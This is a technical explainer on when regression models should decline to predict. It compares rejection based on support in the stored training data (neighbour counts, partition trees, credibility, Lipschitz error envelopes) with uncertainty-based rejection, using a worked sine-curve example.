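# Rejecting predictions that lack support in the training data, compared with uncertainty estimation

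## When a regression model should decline to answer

A regression model predicts a number from a set of measurements, such as the age of a child's skeleton from an X-ray of the hand, the noise of an aerofoil from aerodynamic measurements, or the toxicity of a chemical from its structure. A learning algorithm fits the model to training data, which are examples that pair an input with its correct number (the label). The fitted model then returns a number for any input in the right format. A model trained on hand X-rays will return a bone age even for an X-ray of a foot, with no indication in the output that the prediction is worthless.

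In selective prediction, a system may decline to answer for some inputs, which then go to a person or to a slower, more trusted method. *Selective Prediction Intervals* (Rubi and Katz, 2026) mentions unusual poses, occlusions and rare conditions as cases in the bone-age task that call for a manual reading. Two families of methods decide which inputs to decline. Support-based methods keep the training examples, or a summary of them, to consult at prediction time, and decline when too little of that material is relevant to the input. Uncertainty-based methods estimate how uncertain the model is, for instance from the disagreement among several networks, and decline when the estimate is high.

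### A predictor and a selector

A selective predictor is a pair (f, g). The predictor f maps each input x to a number f(x), and the selector g maps x to 1 (accept) or 0 (reject). The system outputs f(x) only when g(x) = 1. In practice, g nearly always applies a threshold to a score that ranks inputs from safe to doubtful, and accepts those on the safe side. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes uncertainty quantification as an estimation process and selective prediction as an action that relies on it. A system can report an error bar with every prediction without ever rejecting an input.

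Two numbers describe how a selector performs. The acceptance rate is the share of inputs for which the system gives a prediction. The selective risk is the average loss over the accepted predictions only:

R(f, g) = Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) · g(xᵢ) / Σ g(xᵢ)

For regression the loss is usually the squared error. Most papers call the acceptance rate "coverage", but papers on prediction intervals use the same word for the share of intervals that contain the true value. To avoid confusion, Rubi and Katz do not use the word without a qualifier. "Interval coverage" is a safe name for the second meaning.

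Suppose a score ranks five test inputs A, B, C, D, E from safest to most doubtful, and the squared errors turn out to be 0.1, 0.2, 0.6, 0.3 and 2.8. Moving the threshold gives these selective risks:

| Accepted inputs | Acceptance rate | Selective risk | Lowest possible risk at this rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| A, B | 40% | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| A, B, C | 60% | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| A, B, C, D | 80% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
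| all five | 100% | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The risk–coverage curve plots selective risk against acceptance rate. Here the score puts C and D in the wrong order, which raises the risk above that of the best ordering at 60% acceptance but at no other rate. Rejecting E alone cuts the risk from 0.80 to 0.30, whereas a random ordering would average 0.80 at every acceptance rate. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) rescales the area under the curve so that the best possible ordering gets 0 and a random one gets 1. On that scale, the score in the table gets about 0.04 if the five observed errors stand in for expected ones.

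The curve is an average over a particular test set, so it doesn't guarantee anything about a single accepted prediction. It also depends on which inputs the test set contains. A selector that ignores unusual inputs is not penalized if the test set has none. In their survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) therefore require test data that includes examples of the kind of rejection under study.

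*Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know* (Ruggieri and Pugnana, 2025) lists three ways to frame the choice of rejection threshold. The designer can cap the selective risk and accept as many inputs as the cap allows. Alternatively, the designer can set a minimum acceptance rate and minimise the selective risk, usually by choosing the threshold from the scores on a calibration set of examples kept out of training. The third option is to assign a penalty to each rejection and minimise the sum of prediction losses and rejection penalties.

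### Noisy outcomes and missing data

Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish two reasons to reject a prediction. Ambiguity rejection applies when the outcome can vary even for identical inputs. For example, two aerofoils with the same recorded measurements may differ in noise, in which case no model given only those measurements can predict both correctly. Novelty rejection applies when the training data contain nothing like the input. Ruggieri and Pugnana cite a medical example, in which a filter withholds predictions for patients younger than any in the training data.

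These reasons correspond roughly to two kinds of uncertainty. Ambiguity rejection addresses aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the outcome and does not go away with more data of the same kind. Novelty rejection addresses epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge and can be reduced with more data. The distinction predates its use in machine learning; Paplhám and colleagues trace it to risk analysis and reliability engineering in the 1990s.

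Ambiguity does not correspond exactly to noise. Hendrickx and colleagues also classify errors from a wrong model family as ambiguity, such as when a quadratic curve is fitted to a relation that is not quadratic. More data will not fix such an error, but a more flexible model might, so it comes from ignorance rather than noise. Ruggieri and Pugnana count it as epistemic. They divide epistemic uncertainty into doubt about the choice of model and doubt about its fitted parameters, and they assign novelty rejection to the latter.

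Ambiguity rejection, which declines inputs in noisy regions, requires information about how outcomes vary at a given input, P(Y|X), while novelty rejection, which declines unfamiliar inputs, requires information about where the training inputs lie, P(X). According to Hendrickx and colleagues, a model that learns only the relation from input to outcome cannot perform novelty rejection, and a pure density model cannot perform ambiguity rejection. A single confidence number does not distinguish the two cases. Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, observe that when a classifier gives two labels equal probability, it may be extrapolating from dissimilar training inputs, or the input may be truly ambiguous.

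The obvious rule for a regression model that outputs prediction intervals is to reject the wide ones. Rubi and Katz tested how well width predicts two kinds of failure on 18 tabular datasets. They used AUROC, the probability that a failed case has a higher score than a successful one, so 0.5 is chance. Width scored 0.72 for large errors in the point prediction. For intervals that missed the true value it scored 0.38, which is worse than chance, because the misses tended to be in narrow intervals. This is partly because a narrow interval covers fewer values, but a selector that accepts narrow intervals would still have accepted many of the wrong ones. Rubi and Katz describe width as an aleatoric signal that largely fails to register sparsely covered regions and shifts in the data.

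### The conditional-variance rule

Selective regression has a classical answer for the case in which somebody knows the true distribution of inputs and outcomes. Write m(x) for the mean outcome at input x and σ²(x) for the variance of outcomes around that mean, the conditional variance. Let λ be the price of one rejection, in units of squared error. Denis, Hebiri and Zaoui (2020), in *Regression with reject option and application to kNN*, derive the best rule in a few lines. The expected squared error of predicting f(x) splits into two parts:

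expected error at x = (m(x) − f(x))² + σ²(x)

Accepting x is worthwhile when this sum is at most λ. If the distribution is known, the best prediction is m(x), which makes the first term zero. This gives the conditional-variance rule, which predicts m(x) where σ²(x) ≤ λ and rejects everywhere else. If the share of inputs to reject is fixed instead of the penalty for rejecting, the rule rejects the inputs with the highest conditional variance. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) extends the rule to a penalty that varies from input to input.

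The rule ignores how common an input is. *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* (Franc and Paplham, 2025) gives an example in which inputs follow a standard normal distribution, so nearly all of them lie between −3 and 3. The mean outcome is 0.5x + 1 and the conditional variance is 0.1 + 0.04(x + 8)². If each rejection counts as a loss of 1, the rule accepts only inputs between about −12.7 and −3.3, a range that contains about six inputs in ten thousand. It rejects x = 0, where inputs are most common, because the variance there is 2.66, but accepts x = −8, where the variance is 0.1, even though no realistic training set would contain an example near it.

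This is correct for someone who knows the distribution, because the true line makes the outcomes at −8 easy to predict. When the line is fitted to ten examples, the first part of the sum, (m(x) − f(x))², no longer vanishes. This part is the regret, the extra loss from using the fitted function instead of the best possible one. Paplhám and colleagues give the corrected rule for a given predictor, which is to reject when the sum of the aleatoric part and the regret exceeds a threshold. Franc and Paplham also derive a selector that uses only the expected regret and so rejects only where the training data are insufficient. They can compute it in their example because they assume that the true relation is a straight line with known noise, but few applications come with such knowledge.

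The regret also distinguishes novelty rejection from detecting unusual inputs for its own sake. Paplhám and colleagues point out that the best detector of inputs from a foreign source compares how probable an input is under that source and under the training source. That comparison does not involve the prediction loss. An input can be very unusual and still easy to predict if the fitted function happens to continue correctly.

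In practice the designer doesn't know σ²(x) either, and usually plugs in an estimate. Denis and colleagues fit a predictor, fit a second model to its squared residuals, and reject inputs where the second model's output is largest. This can work well on data like the training data. On 1,503 measurements of aerofoil noise, rejecting half of the inputs roughly halved the error of a random forest. On a smaller set of 546 chemicals, however, the error of a support vector machine (another standard regression method) did not fall steadily as rejections increased. Denis and colleagues suspected a poor variance estimate. When they used a random forest to estimate the variance and kept the support vector machine for the predictions, the error did fall steadily.

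That repair needs residuals, which exist only where there are labelled examples. The convergence result that Denis and colleagues prove for nearest-neighbour estimates assumes that the density of inputs stays above some positive constant throughout the region of interest, so that enough data would leave no gaps. Cheng and colleagues call the conditional variance "difficult or even impossible" to obtain, so instead of estimating it they train the selector directly, as a classifier that learns to accept when the squared error is below the penalty for declining to predict. But the classifier also learns from errors at training inputs, so in an empty region its output is an extrapolation, like the predictor's. A model that outputs its own variance has a similar problem. *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) derives the same threshold rule for a model with a Gaussian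 predictive distribution, using the model's variance in place of σ²(x). The decision is then only as good as that variance, which has not been checked against data in an empty region.

### One idea under several names

Support-based rejection targets these empty regions. It has no single established name and appears in the reject-option literature as novelty rejection, outlier rejection or distance rejection.

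Chemists who predict molecular properties call the region in which they trust a model its applicability domain. The software library *Scikit-fingerprints* (2026) implements 11 ways to define this region, including distance to the nearest training molecules, the convex hull of the training data, and leverage, a classical statistic for how extreme an input is relative to the rest. Materials scientists call the region the "domain of applicability". *Accelerated Discovery of Materials with Extreme Work Functions through Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Fidelity Screening* (2026) defines it using a distance computed from the density of training data around a candidate material. Larger distances went with larger errors and less reliable uncertainty estimates, so relying on the uncertainty estimate alone could miss poor predictions.

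In environmental mapping, the region where a model's predictions have support in the training data is called the "area of applicability", a term Meyer and Pebesma proposed in 2021. According to *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* (2026), the method measures how dissimilar each place on the map is to the training data. It sets the limit using the dissimilarity that occurred during cross-validation, which repeatedly tests a model on held-back parts of its data. The accuracy estimated by cross-validation no longer applies to places outside this limit.

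The term "credibility" comes from conformal prediction, which judges a candidate label by how well it fits in with earlier examples. *A tutorial on conformal prediction* (2007) illustrates it by predicting an iris's species from its sepal length. For one flower, the predicted species has a confidence of 92% and a credibility of 32% under one measure of fit, and 96% and 8% under another. Confidence is high because the other species fits even worse, while credibility is low because the flower is unusual for either species. *Model Agnostic Local Explanations of Reject* (2022) uses credibility as a score for rejection and describes it as "how well the training set supports the prediction". A domain method checks only for training examples near the input, whereas credibility also depends on the predicted label, so a system can reject a prediction even when the input has many neighbours, if their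 labels disagree with it.

### Eight training points and three queries

A very small dataset is enough to compare all of these methods. It has one input, eight training examples, and labels from the sine function (with the input in radians) rounded to two decimals:

| Input | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 4 | 4.5 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 0.00 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.91 | −0.76 | −0.98 | −0.96 |

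The model receives three queries: 1.2, 3 and 7. The first lies among the data, 0.2 from the nearest training input. The second lies in the middle of a gap, 1 from the training inputs on either side. The third lies outside the data, 2 beyond the last training input. The true values are 0.93, 0.14 and 0.66 respectively, but the model has only the eight training points.

Apart from rounding, the outcomes have no noise, so the conditional variance is zero everywhere. The classical rule therefore accepts all three queries at any positive penalty for declining. Estimating the variance from the data changes little. The nearest-neighbour version of Denis and colleagues, with three neighbours, predicts the mean of the three nearest labels and estimates the variance as the mean of the squared residuals at those three points. At 1.2 it predicts 0.77 with an estimated variance of 0.004, and the actual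 squared error is 0.03. At 7 it predicts −0.90 with an estimated variance of 0.010, and the actual squared error is 2.42. A query at 700 would have the same three neighbours as the query at 7, and so the same prediction and small estimated variance.

A sensible selector would accept the prediction at 1.2 and reject the one at 7. The prediction at 3 is harder to judge. A straight line between the neighbouring examples gives 0.08 there, close to the true 0.14, but a function with a tall spike between 2 and 4 would fit the eight labels just as well. Whether to accept the prediction depends on how much the function could change across that gap, which the training data alone cannot determine.

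## Storing training data as evidence and scoring the support for a prediction

Support-based rejection decides cases like the query at 3 with a rule set by convention, such as requiring at least two training inputs within 0.4 of the query. The query at 1.2 has training inputs 0.2 and 0.3 away, so the system accepts it. The queries at 3 and 7 have none within 0.4, so the system rejects both.

This rule works with any predictor because it uses only the training inputs. How well it works depends on what the designer stores, how they measure distance, and where they set the threshold.

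### What the knowledge base contains

The two-neighbour rule requires only the inputs. If the knowledge base also holds the labels, the system can compare a prediction with the outcomes of similar cases.

Storing the model's errors is useful because a model can fit badly even where it had plenty of data. *To Trust or Not to Trust a Regressor* (2021) presents a score called RETRO, which measures distance to the training examples that remain after discarding the 10% with the largest absolute error. In the eight-point example, this removes about one point. If the model fits worst at 1.5, the query at 1.2 loses one of its two neighbours and the rule rejects it. RETRO uses errors on the training data, which are tiny everywhere if a network has memorised its labels. Errors on held-out examples, for instance from cross-validation, don't have this problem.

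Storing where each example came from also helps. Ten X-rays of the same child count as ten neighbours for an eleventh image, but they show how only one child's skeleton developed. If the system stores which patient each image belongs to, it can count patients instead. The designer can also remove everything an instrument recorded if it is found to have been faulty.

Storing the full training set takes memory, and searching it takes time. Virani, Iyer and Yang (2020), in *Justification-Based Reliability in Machine Learning*, use ball trees, an index that keeps the average search time roughly proportional to the logarithm of the number of examples. Memory still grows in proportion to the number of examples, and they call the search impractical for the large convolutional layers of modern image networks. Papernot and McDaniel use locality-sensitive hashing, which tends to put similar vectors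 in the same bucket, so the search only compares the query with the examples in its bucket.

### Distance in physical variables or in feature space

The distance between raw measurements depends on their units. If one variable is a temperature in kelvin and another a pressure in pascals, a physically negligible difference of 10 pascals counts as much as a difference of 10 kelvin. Dividing each variable by its standard deviation removes the effect of units, but irrelevant variables can still make two inputs with the same outcome look far apart.

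For images, distance between raw pixels is a poor guide to similarity, so most methods measure distance in feature space, meaning between a network's internal representations. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, found that their score generally worked better on a network's later layers. According to Virani and colleagues, this is because training pulls examples of the same class together, so distance in later layers better reflects similarity in meaning. However, a network can also give an unusual input a representation close to those of familiar inputs, and distance in that layer will then not reveal that the input is unusual. Virani and colleagues therefore combine a layer near the input with one near the output.

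A radius that suits one layer may not suit the next. If two inputs are at most ε apart in layer i, their distance in layer i + 1 is at most

L · √λ · ε

where L is the most that the activation function can stretch a distance (1 for the common ReLU function) and λ is the largest eigenvalue of WWᵀ, with W the weight matrix. For L = 1 and λ = 9, a radius of 0.4 grows to 1.2. The bound is loose in most directions, so Virani and colleagues propose tuning the radii on validation data instead.

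### Four support scores

Let x₁, …, xₙ be the stored inputs and d a distance. The main scores are:

- the number of neighbours within a radius r: N(x) = number of i with d(x, xᵢ) ≤ r
- the distance to the k-th neighbour: Dₖ(x) = k-th smallest of d(x, x₁), …, d(x, xₙ)
- the kernel-weighted mass of nearby data: K(x) = Σ exp(−d(x, xᵢ)² / 2h²), where h sets how fast the weight falls with distance
- the Mahalanobis distance: M(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − μ)), where μ is the mean of the stored inputs and S their covariance matrix

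A large count or mass means strong support, while a large distance means weak support. For the three queries the scores are:

| Score | 1.2 | 3 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours within 0.4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Distance to the second neighbour | 0.3 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Kernel mass, h = 0.4 | 2.00 | 0.09 | 0.000004 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.58 | 0.36 | 2.43 |

The count and the k-th distance lead to the same decisions. For example, at least two neighbours lie within 0.4 exactly when the second-nearest neighbour is at most 0.4 away. Using the k-th distance lets the designer change the radius later without searching again.

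Kernel mass has no distance cutoff, so many distant examples can make up for the lack of a close one. With h = 0.4, an example at distance 1 contributes 0.044, so 23 of them outweigh one example at the query itself. Dividing the mass by n and a constant gives a density estimate. The undivided mass is often a better measure of support, because collecting more data far away lowers the density at 1.2 without removing any evidence there.

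The Mahalanobis distance ranks the three queries in the wrong order. It rates 3 as the best supported because 3 is close to the overall mean of 2.31, which itself lies in the gap between the training inputs. The method needs little storage, only a mean and a covariance matrix, but it suits data that form a single, roughly elliptical cloud. Here the system can instead treat the five inputs from 0 to 2 and the three from 4 to 5 as separate clusters, and measure the distance to the nearer one in that cluster's standard deviations. The three queries then score 0.25, 2.5 and 5.0, which is a sensible order.

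### Setting the threshold

The radius of 0.4 gives the right answer for the three queries but is a poor choice for this dataset. The rule rejects a query at exactly 1, even though 1 is a training input, because that is the only example within 0.4 and the next ones are 0.5 away. The rule accepts only six short stretches between adjacent training inputs, such as 1.1 to 1.4. A radius of 0.5 accepts only queries from 0 to 2 and from 4 to 5. A radius of 1 is too large, because it accepts the query at 3.

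The spacing of the training data is therefore a natural starting point. Jiang and colleagues use it to filter out outliers before computing their score. For each training example, they find the smallest radius that contains k examples, counting the example itself. They then choose the smallest cut-off that at most a fraction α of these radii exceed, and discard the examples whose radii exceed it. The same calculation can set a rejection threshold. With k = 2, every training input in the running example has a radius of 0.5, so the cut-off is 0.5 for any α below 1.

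The spacing of the training inputs shows which new inputs are unusual, but not how large the errors are at a given distance. Measuring those errors requires labelled examples, and guaranteeing an error rate also requires assumptions about where future inputs come from.

*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses stored data as evidence against a prediction. It stores states in which a robot's control policy made an error, and treats a new state as suspect if it is close to one of them. The threshold for closeness is computed from the same error states, so the method needs no separate calibration set, which matters when few errors have been recorded. If error states are independent draws from one distribution, the suspect region contains a chosen share of future error states. The same could be done for regression by storing inputs on which the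 model made large errors. But such a system only catches failures that resemble earlier ones, and would accept a query at 7 if nobody had recorded an error near 7.

### The feature space partitioning tree

A neighbour search scores one query at a time. Gu and Easwaran (2019), in *Towards Safe Machine Learning for CPS*, instead divide the whole input space into boxes in advance and score each box, so engineers can see where data are missing and collect more. (CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, such as chemical plants and robots. "Feature" here means an input variable, not an internal representation.)

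They start from the idea that a model needs more examples to cover a larger volume. They trained a neural network on a sine curve, with 40 examples between 0 and 5 and 10 examples between 10 and 15. It fitted the curve better between 0 and 5 than between 10 and 15, and very badly between 5 and 10, where it had no examples.

Gu and Easwaran find the sparse boxes by growing a decision tree that separates the real points from artificial ones spread evenly over the input space. The method doesn't have to generate the artificial points. They are evenly spread, so the position of a cut determines how many fall on each side. For example, cutting a box at 40% of its length puts 40% of its artificial points on one side.

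At each step the tree tests cuts close to the training values and calculates how much each would reduce the Gini index, which measures how mixed the real and artificial points are. It multiplies this gain by the variable's importance and by the box's length along that variable, to avoid cutting on irrelevant variables or producing very thin boxes. Before each cut, it resets the number of artificial points to the number of real points in the box. Otherwise, a few cuts in a high-dimensional space would leave almost no artificial points. The tree stops dividing a box when several cuts in a row bring almost no gain, which indicates that the real points are spread evenly inside it.

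The score of a box R is

S(R) = Σⱼ fⱼ · n / (n + wⱼ · E)

where n is the number of training examples in the box, fⱼ is the importance of variable j, and wⱼ is the share of that variable's full range that the box covers. Gu and Easwaran set E to the total number of examples divided by the number of variables. For regression, the system outputs the prediction if the score of the input's box is at least a threshold t, and rejects it otherwise.

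The running example has one variable, so f = 1 and E = 8. Suppose the tree cuts just below 2 and just below 4. The left box has four examples over 40% of the range and scores 4 / (4 + 3.2) = 0.56. The middle box has only the example at 2 and scores 0.24, and the right box has three examples over 20% of the range and scores 0.65. With t = 0.5, the system accepts 1.2 and rejects 3.

The system needs a separate check that the input lies within the training range. The outer limits of the tree are the smallest and largest training values, 0 and 5, so a query at 7 is out of range. If the system only follows the cuts, it puts 7 in the right-hand box, because 7 is greater than 4, and gives it the highest score.

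Gu and Easwaran tested the rule on two regression tasks, predicting the silica content of iron ore concentrate from 22 variables and the torque of a robot arm from 21. They report that rejecting low-scoring inputs reduced the mean and maximum error. The test examples were drawn at random from the same datasets as the training examples, so the experiments show that the score identifies regions where the training data is sparse, but not how well it works on inputs from other sources.

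Gu and Easwaran found that the tree score added information to a neural network's own confidence on one classification dataset but little on another. On a breast cancer dataset, among predictions the network made with at least 80% confidence, those with a tree score of at least 0.2 were correct 91.6% of the time, against 82.1% for the rest. The network's average confidence was almost the same in both groups (99.2% and 98.1%). On a robot navigation task, a similar split gave accuracies of 92.5% and 92.1%. Gu and Easwaran also note that the amount of data predicts performance only if the model neither overfits nor underfits. For example, a model that always outputs zero is no better where data are plentiful.

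### Support for the predicted value

Input support means that training data lie near the input, so it does not depend on what the model predicts. If one model predicts 0.93 at 1.2 and another predicts −0.5, both predictions pass the two-neighbour rule. Output support means that the labels of those nearby data agree with the prediction. The two neighbours of 1.2 have labels 0.84 and 1.00, which support 0.93 but not −0.5.

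Much of the work on output support concerns classifiers, where agreement simply means having the same label. In Papernot and McDaniel's deep k-nearest neighbours, the system finds, for each layer of the network, the k training examples whose representations are closest to the query's. They used k = 75. The nonconformity of a candidate label j is the number of neighbours, over all layers, with a different label:

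α(x, j) = Σ over layers (number of neighbours with label ≠ j)

The system also computes nonconformity for each example in a calibration set, using the true labels. The p-value of a candidate label is the share of calibration examples whose nonconformity is at least as high as the candidate's. The system predicts the label with the highest p-value, and that p-value is the prediction's credibility. For example, a network with four layers yields 300 neighbours. If 30 of them disagree with the predicted label, and 60 of 750 calibration examples have at least 30 disagreements, the credibility is 0.08.

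On images that were distorted or came from classes absent from the training data, credibility was below 10%, while the network's own confidence was 20% to 50%. Accuracy on three ordinary image datasets changed by at most 0.3 percentage points.

This score counts disagreements but doesn't measure how far away the neighbours are. The search always returns 75 neighbours per layer, so the method can only detect an unfamiliar input if their labels conflict. This can fail in regression. In the running example, the three nearest labels agree more closely at 7 than at 1.2, so output support alone would favour the three-neighbour prediction at 7, which is badly wrong.

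Jiang and colleagues do use distances. Their trust score, computed after the outlier filter, is

trust score = distance to the nearest other class / distance to the predicted class

A score below 1 means that the input is closer to another class than to the predicted one. Because the score is a ratio, it doesn't measure absolute distance. An input at distance 1 from the predicted class and 3 from the nearest other class scores 3, and so does an input at distances 10 and 30. Jiang and colleagues prove that, under assumptions about how the classes are distributed, a high score means that the classifier probably agrees with the best possible classifier. The prediction can still be wrong, because even the best possible classifier makes mistakes where classes overlap. Jiang and colleagues leave the choice of a rejection threshold to the user.

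### Empty and conflicting neighbourhoods

Virani and colleagues keep weak input support and weak output support apart. They borrow from the philosophical idea that knowledge requires a justified belief. The classifier's prediction is the belief, and the labels of nearby training examples are the justification. For each chosen layer, the system collects the set of labels in the neighbourhood of the query. If the neighbourhood is empty in any layer, the justification is empty. Otherwise it is the union of the sets. There are three possible outcomes:

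- "I know": the justification contains the predicted label and no other.
- "I may know": it contains the predicted label and at least one other.
- "I don't know": it does not contain the predicted label, for instance because it is empty.

A neighbourhood can be the k nearest examples or all examples within a fixed radius, and only a neighbourhood defined by a fixed radius can be empty. As the radius shrinks to zero, every answer becomes "I don't know", and as it grows without limit, every answer becomes "I may know". Virani and colleagues choose the radius that gives the most "I know" answers on validation data.

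They compared both kinds of neighbourhood with a threshold on the network's highest class probability, and tuned all three methods so that each labelled a similar share of the unaltered data "I know". The table gives these shares for two of their six datasets, before and after they altered the inputs. The adversarial inputs are digits with small changes designed to make the network fail.

| Inputs | Probability threshold | k nearest | Fixed radius |
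|---|---|---|---|
| Power-grid stability, unaltered | 66.1% | 69.2% | 61.5% |
| Power-grid stability, large noise | 93.3% | 77.6% | 0.1% |
| Handwritten digits, unaltered | 62.2% | 67.1% | 59.0% |
| Handwritten digits, adversarial | 85.1% | 22.2% | 0.0% |

With large noise, the probability threshold accepted more of the power-grid inputs than before, and only 43.3% of the accepted predictions were correct. The fixed radius rejected nearly all of these inputs. It did worse on adversarial traffic signs, where it labeled 14.0% of inputs "I know" and only 1.5% of those predictions were correct.

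A single number may not distinguish an empty neighbourhood from a conflicting one. *A Note on k-NN Gating in RAG* (2026) studies language models that retrieve stored evidence. It multiplies a weight for the closeness of the retrieved neighbours by the model's disagreement with their most common label. A high product means that the model's answer contradicts good evidence. A low product can mean either that the answer agrees with good evidence or that there is no good evidence, so it doesn't justify accepting an answer on its own.

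### What regression requires

None of the three classification methods applies directly to regression, because two labels are almost never equal and there is no "other class". The designer has to decide how close a neighbour's label must be to count as agreement.

A fixed tolerance on the labels can reject correct predictions where the function is steep. For example, the query 0.25 lies between training inputs 0 and 0.5, which have labels 0.00 and 0.48. The correct prediction, 0.25, differs from both labels by more than 0.2, so neither neighbour supports it at a tolerance of 0.1. At 1.2, where the curve is flatter, both neighbours support the correct prediction at the same tolerance.

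Fitting a line through the neighbours and comparing the prediction with the value on that line works better. The line gives 0.24 at 0.25 and 0.90 at 1.2, both within 0.03 of the true value. A regression version of deep k-nearest neighbours could use the gap between the prediction and the line as its nonconformity, and compute credibility by comparing that gap with the gaps on calibration examples. It would still need a limit on the distance to the neighbours to reject the query at 7. RETRO takes a simpler approach, replacing the comparison between classes with the distance to similar examples in its reference set.

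Few recent papers propose using stored data instead of uncertainty estimation for regression. Rubi and Katz describe selective regression as comparatively unexplored. They say that existing methods put a threshold on a trained model's uncertainty score, apart from a few experiments that train the selector together with the predictor. *Leveraging Data to Say No* (2026) uses stored data to compute a score that depends on both the input and the prediction, but it covers images paired with text rather than regression. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* covers regression but uses no stored examples. Its method compares the final model's prediction with those of earlier versions saved during training, and rejects inputs on which versions from late in training still disagree with the final prediction.

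### Testing a Bayesian network region by region

Using neighbour scores means assuming that a model is reliable where it had training data. Walker, Reith-Braun and colleagues test this assumption in *Identifying Trust Regions of Bayesian Neural Networks*. A Bayesian neural network has probability distributions instead of fixed weights, so it outputs a distribution for each prediction. Calculating these distributions exactly is infeasible, and the usual approximations often give wrong uncertainties. Walker and colleagues trust a prediction only if the input is close to the training data and the predicted distributions in that region match the outcomes of test examples.

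To find candidate regions, the method trains two networks on the same data, one with slow but accurate sampling and one with a faster approximation. Their predicted distributions should differ most where training data are missing. The method measures this difference at every test input and divides the input range where the difference exceeds a critical value. Each region must contain a minimum number of test examples, except the outermost regions, which may have fewer.

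They then apply a statistical test to each region. One option is to count how many outcomes fall inside the network's 95% intervals and to reject the region if the share is significantly different from 95%. Another is to average the squared errors after dividing each by its predicted variance:

T = (1/S) Σ (yₛ − μₛ)² / σₛ²

where S is the number of test examples in the region, and μₛ and σₛ² are the predicted mean and variance. A well-calibrated network gives a value near 1. A much higher value means that the predictions are biased or their variances too small, and a much lower value means that the variances are too large. This test assumes normally distributed outcomes, whereas the interval count does not.

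In one experiment the true function was y = x³ plus noise with a standard deviation of 3. The 2,000 training inputs lay between −5 and 5, and Walker and colleagues removed the middle 30%. The 2,400 test inputs ranged from −6 to 6. Both tests rejected the regions beyond −5 and 5 for every approximation method. In the gap, two of the four methods passed although the network had seen no data there. The gap runs from about −1.5 to 1.5, where x³ stays between −3.4 and 3.4, so the curve moves little compared with the noise, which makes this result less surprising. A neighbour count would have rejected these two methods' good predictions in the gap.

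Poorly calibrated predictions can still pass a test. The experiment used at least 200 test examples per region and a significance level of 1%. At those settings, a region of 200 examples whose 95% intervals really contain only 90% of outcomes would pass the interval test about half the time. Walker and colleagues demonstrated the method only for functions with one input, and finding regions when there are many inputs remains future work.

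The method also needs labelled test data in every region it judges, including regions without training data. To judge the query at 3, someone would have to measure outcomes between 2 and 4, and those measurements could just as well go into the training set.

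## Error bounds that hold for every accepted prediction

Bounding the error at 3 without measuring outcomes there requires an assumption that rules out a tall spike between 2 and 4. One could assume that the function changes no faster than a known rate, or that it belongs to a known family, such as straight lines. Either assumption lets a selector guarantee a limit on the error of each accepted prediction, which is stronger than a limit on their average error.

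### The Lipschitz envelope

A function f has Lipschitz constant L if its value changes by at most L per unit of distance:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · d(x, x′) for all x and x′

The sine has L = 1, because its slope is never steeper than 1. Suppose also that every label yᵢ is within ε of the true value f(xᵢ), and write dᵢ for the distance from the query x to the training input xᵢ. The true value at xᵢ is at most yᵢ + ε, and the function can rise by at most L · dᵢ between xᵢ and x. So f(x) is at most yᵢ + ε + L · dᵢ, and by the same argument at least yᵢ − ε − L · dᵢ. Every training example gives such a pair of limits, and the tightest ones form the envelope:

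max over i of (yᵢ − ε − L·dᵢ) ≤ f(x) ≤ min over i of (yᵢ + ε + L·dᵢ)

Calliess (2017), in *Lazily Adapted Constant Kinky Inference for Nonparametric Regression and Model-Reference Adaptive Control*, calls the two ends of the interval the floor and the ceiling. He notes that narrowing the interval requires further assumptions about the function. A model's error at x is at most the distance from its output to the farther end. The midpoint minimizes that distance, so it has the smallest worst-case error of any prediction.

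For the running example, let L = 1 and ε = 0.1. This ε is larger than needed, because rounding changes the labels by at most 0.005. The system predicts the midpoint of the envelope, so the error bound is half the envelope's width. It accepts a query if this bound is at most 0.5. The last two columns repeat the calculation with L = 2.

| Query | Envelope, L = 1 | Error bound | Actual error | Envelope, L = 2 | Error bound |
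|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | [0.60, 1.14] | 0.27 | 0.06 | [0.34, 1.34] | 0.50 |
| 3 | [−0.19, 0.34] | 0.27 | 0.07 | [−1.19, 1.34] | 1.27 |
| 7 | [−3.06, 1.14] | 2.10 | 1.62 | [−5.06, 3.14] | 4.10 |

With L = 1, the system accepts 1.2 and 3 but rejects 7. With L = 2, it also rejects 3 and only narrowly accepts 1.2.

The envelope also works for a model that doesn't predict the midpoint. If a network outputs 0.93 for the input 1.2, its error is at most 0.33. If it outputs −0.5 for the same input, the bound is 1.64 and the system rejects the prediction. The bound therefore depends on both input support, which determines the width of the envelope, and output support, which determines where the prediction lies relative to it. The bound also works where the function is steep. For the input 0.25, the envelope is [0.13, 0.35], so the correct prediction of 0.25 has an error bound of 0.12, whereas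 comparing it with the neighbours' labels at a tolerance of 0.1 led to a rejection.

Calliess lets the designer add known limits on the outcome. If the designer knows that the outcome always lies between −1 and 1, they can narrow the envelope at input 7 to [−1, 1]. This reduces the error bound from 2.10 to 1, which is still too large to accept.

### Why a distance threshold is not enough

The system accepts the query at 3 with L = 1, although the two-neighbour rule rejects it. The labels at 2 and 4 differ by 1.67 over a distance of 2, which is close to the largest change that L = 1 allows. The function therefore has to fall almost steadily between them, and its value at 3 can vary little. If the labels at 4, 4.5 and 5 had all been 0.91, the envelope at 3 would be [−0.19, 2.01] and the system would reject the query, even though the distances to the data would be the same.

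So close neighbours are neither necessary nor sufficient for a query to be safe. For a function with L = 3, the error bound at 1.2 is 0.70, which exceeds the tolerance even though two training inputs lie within 0.4 of that query.

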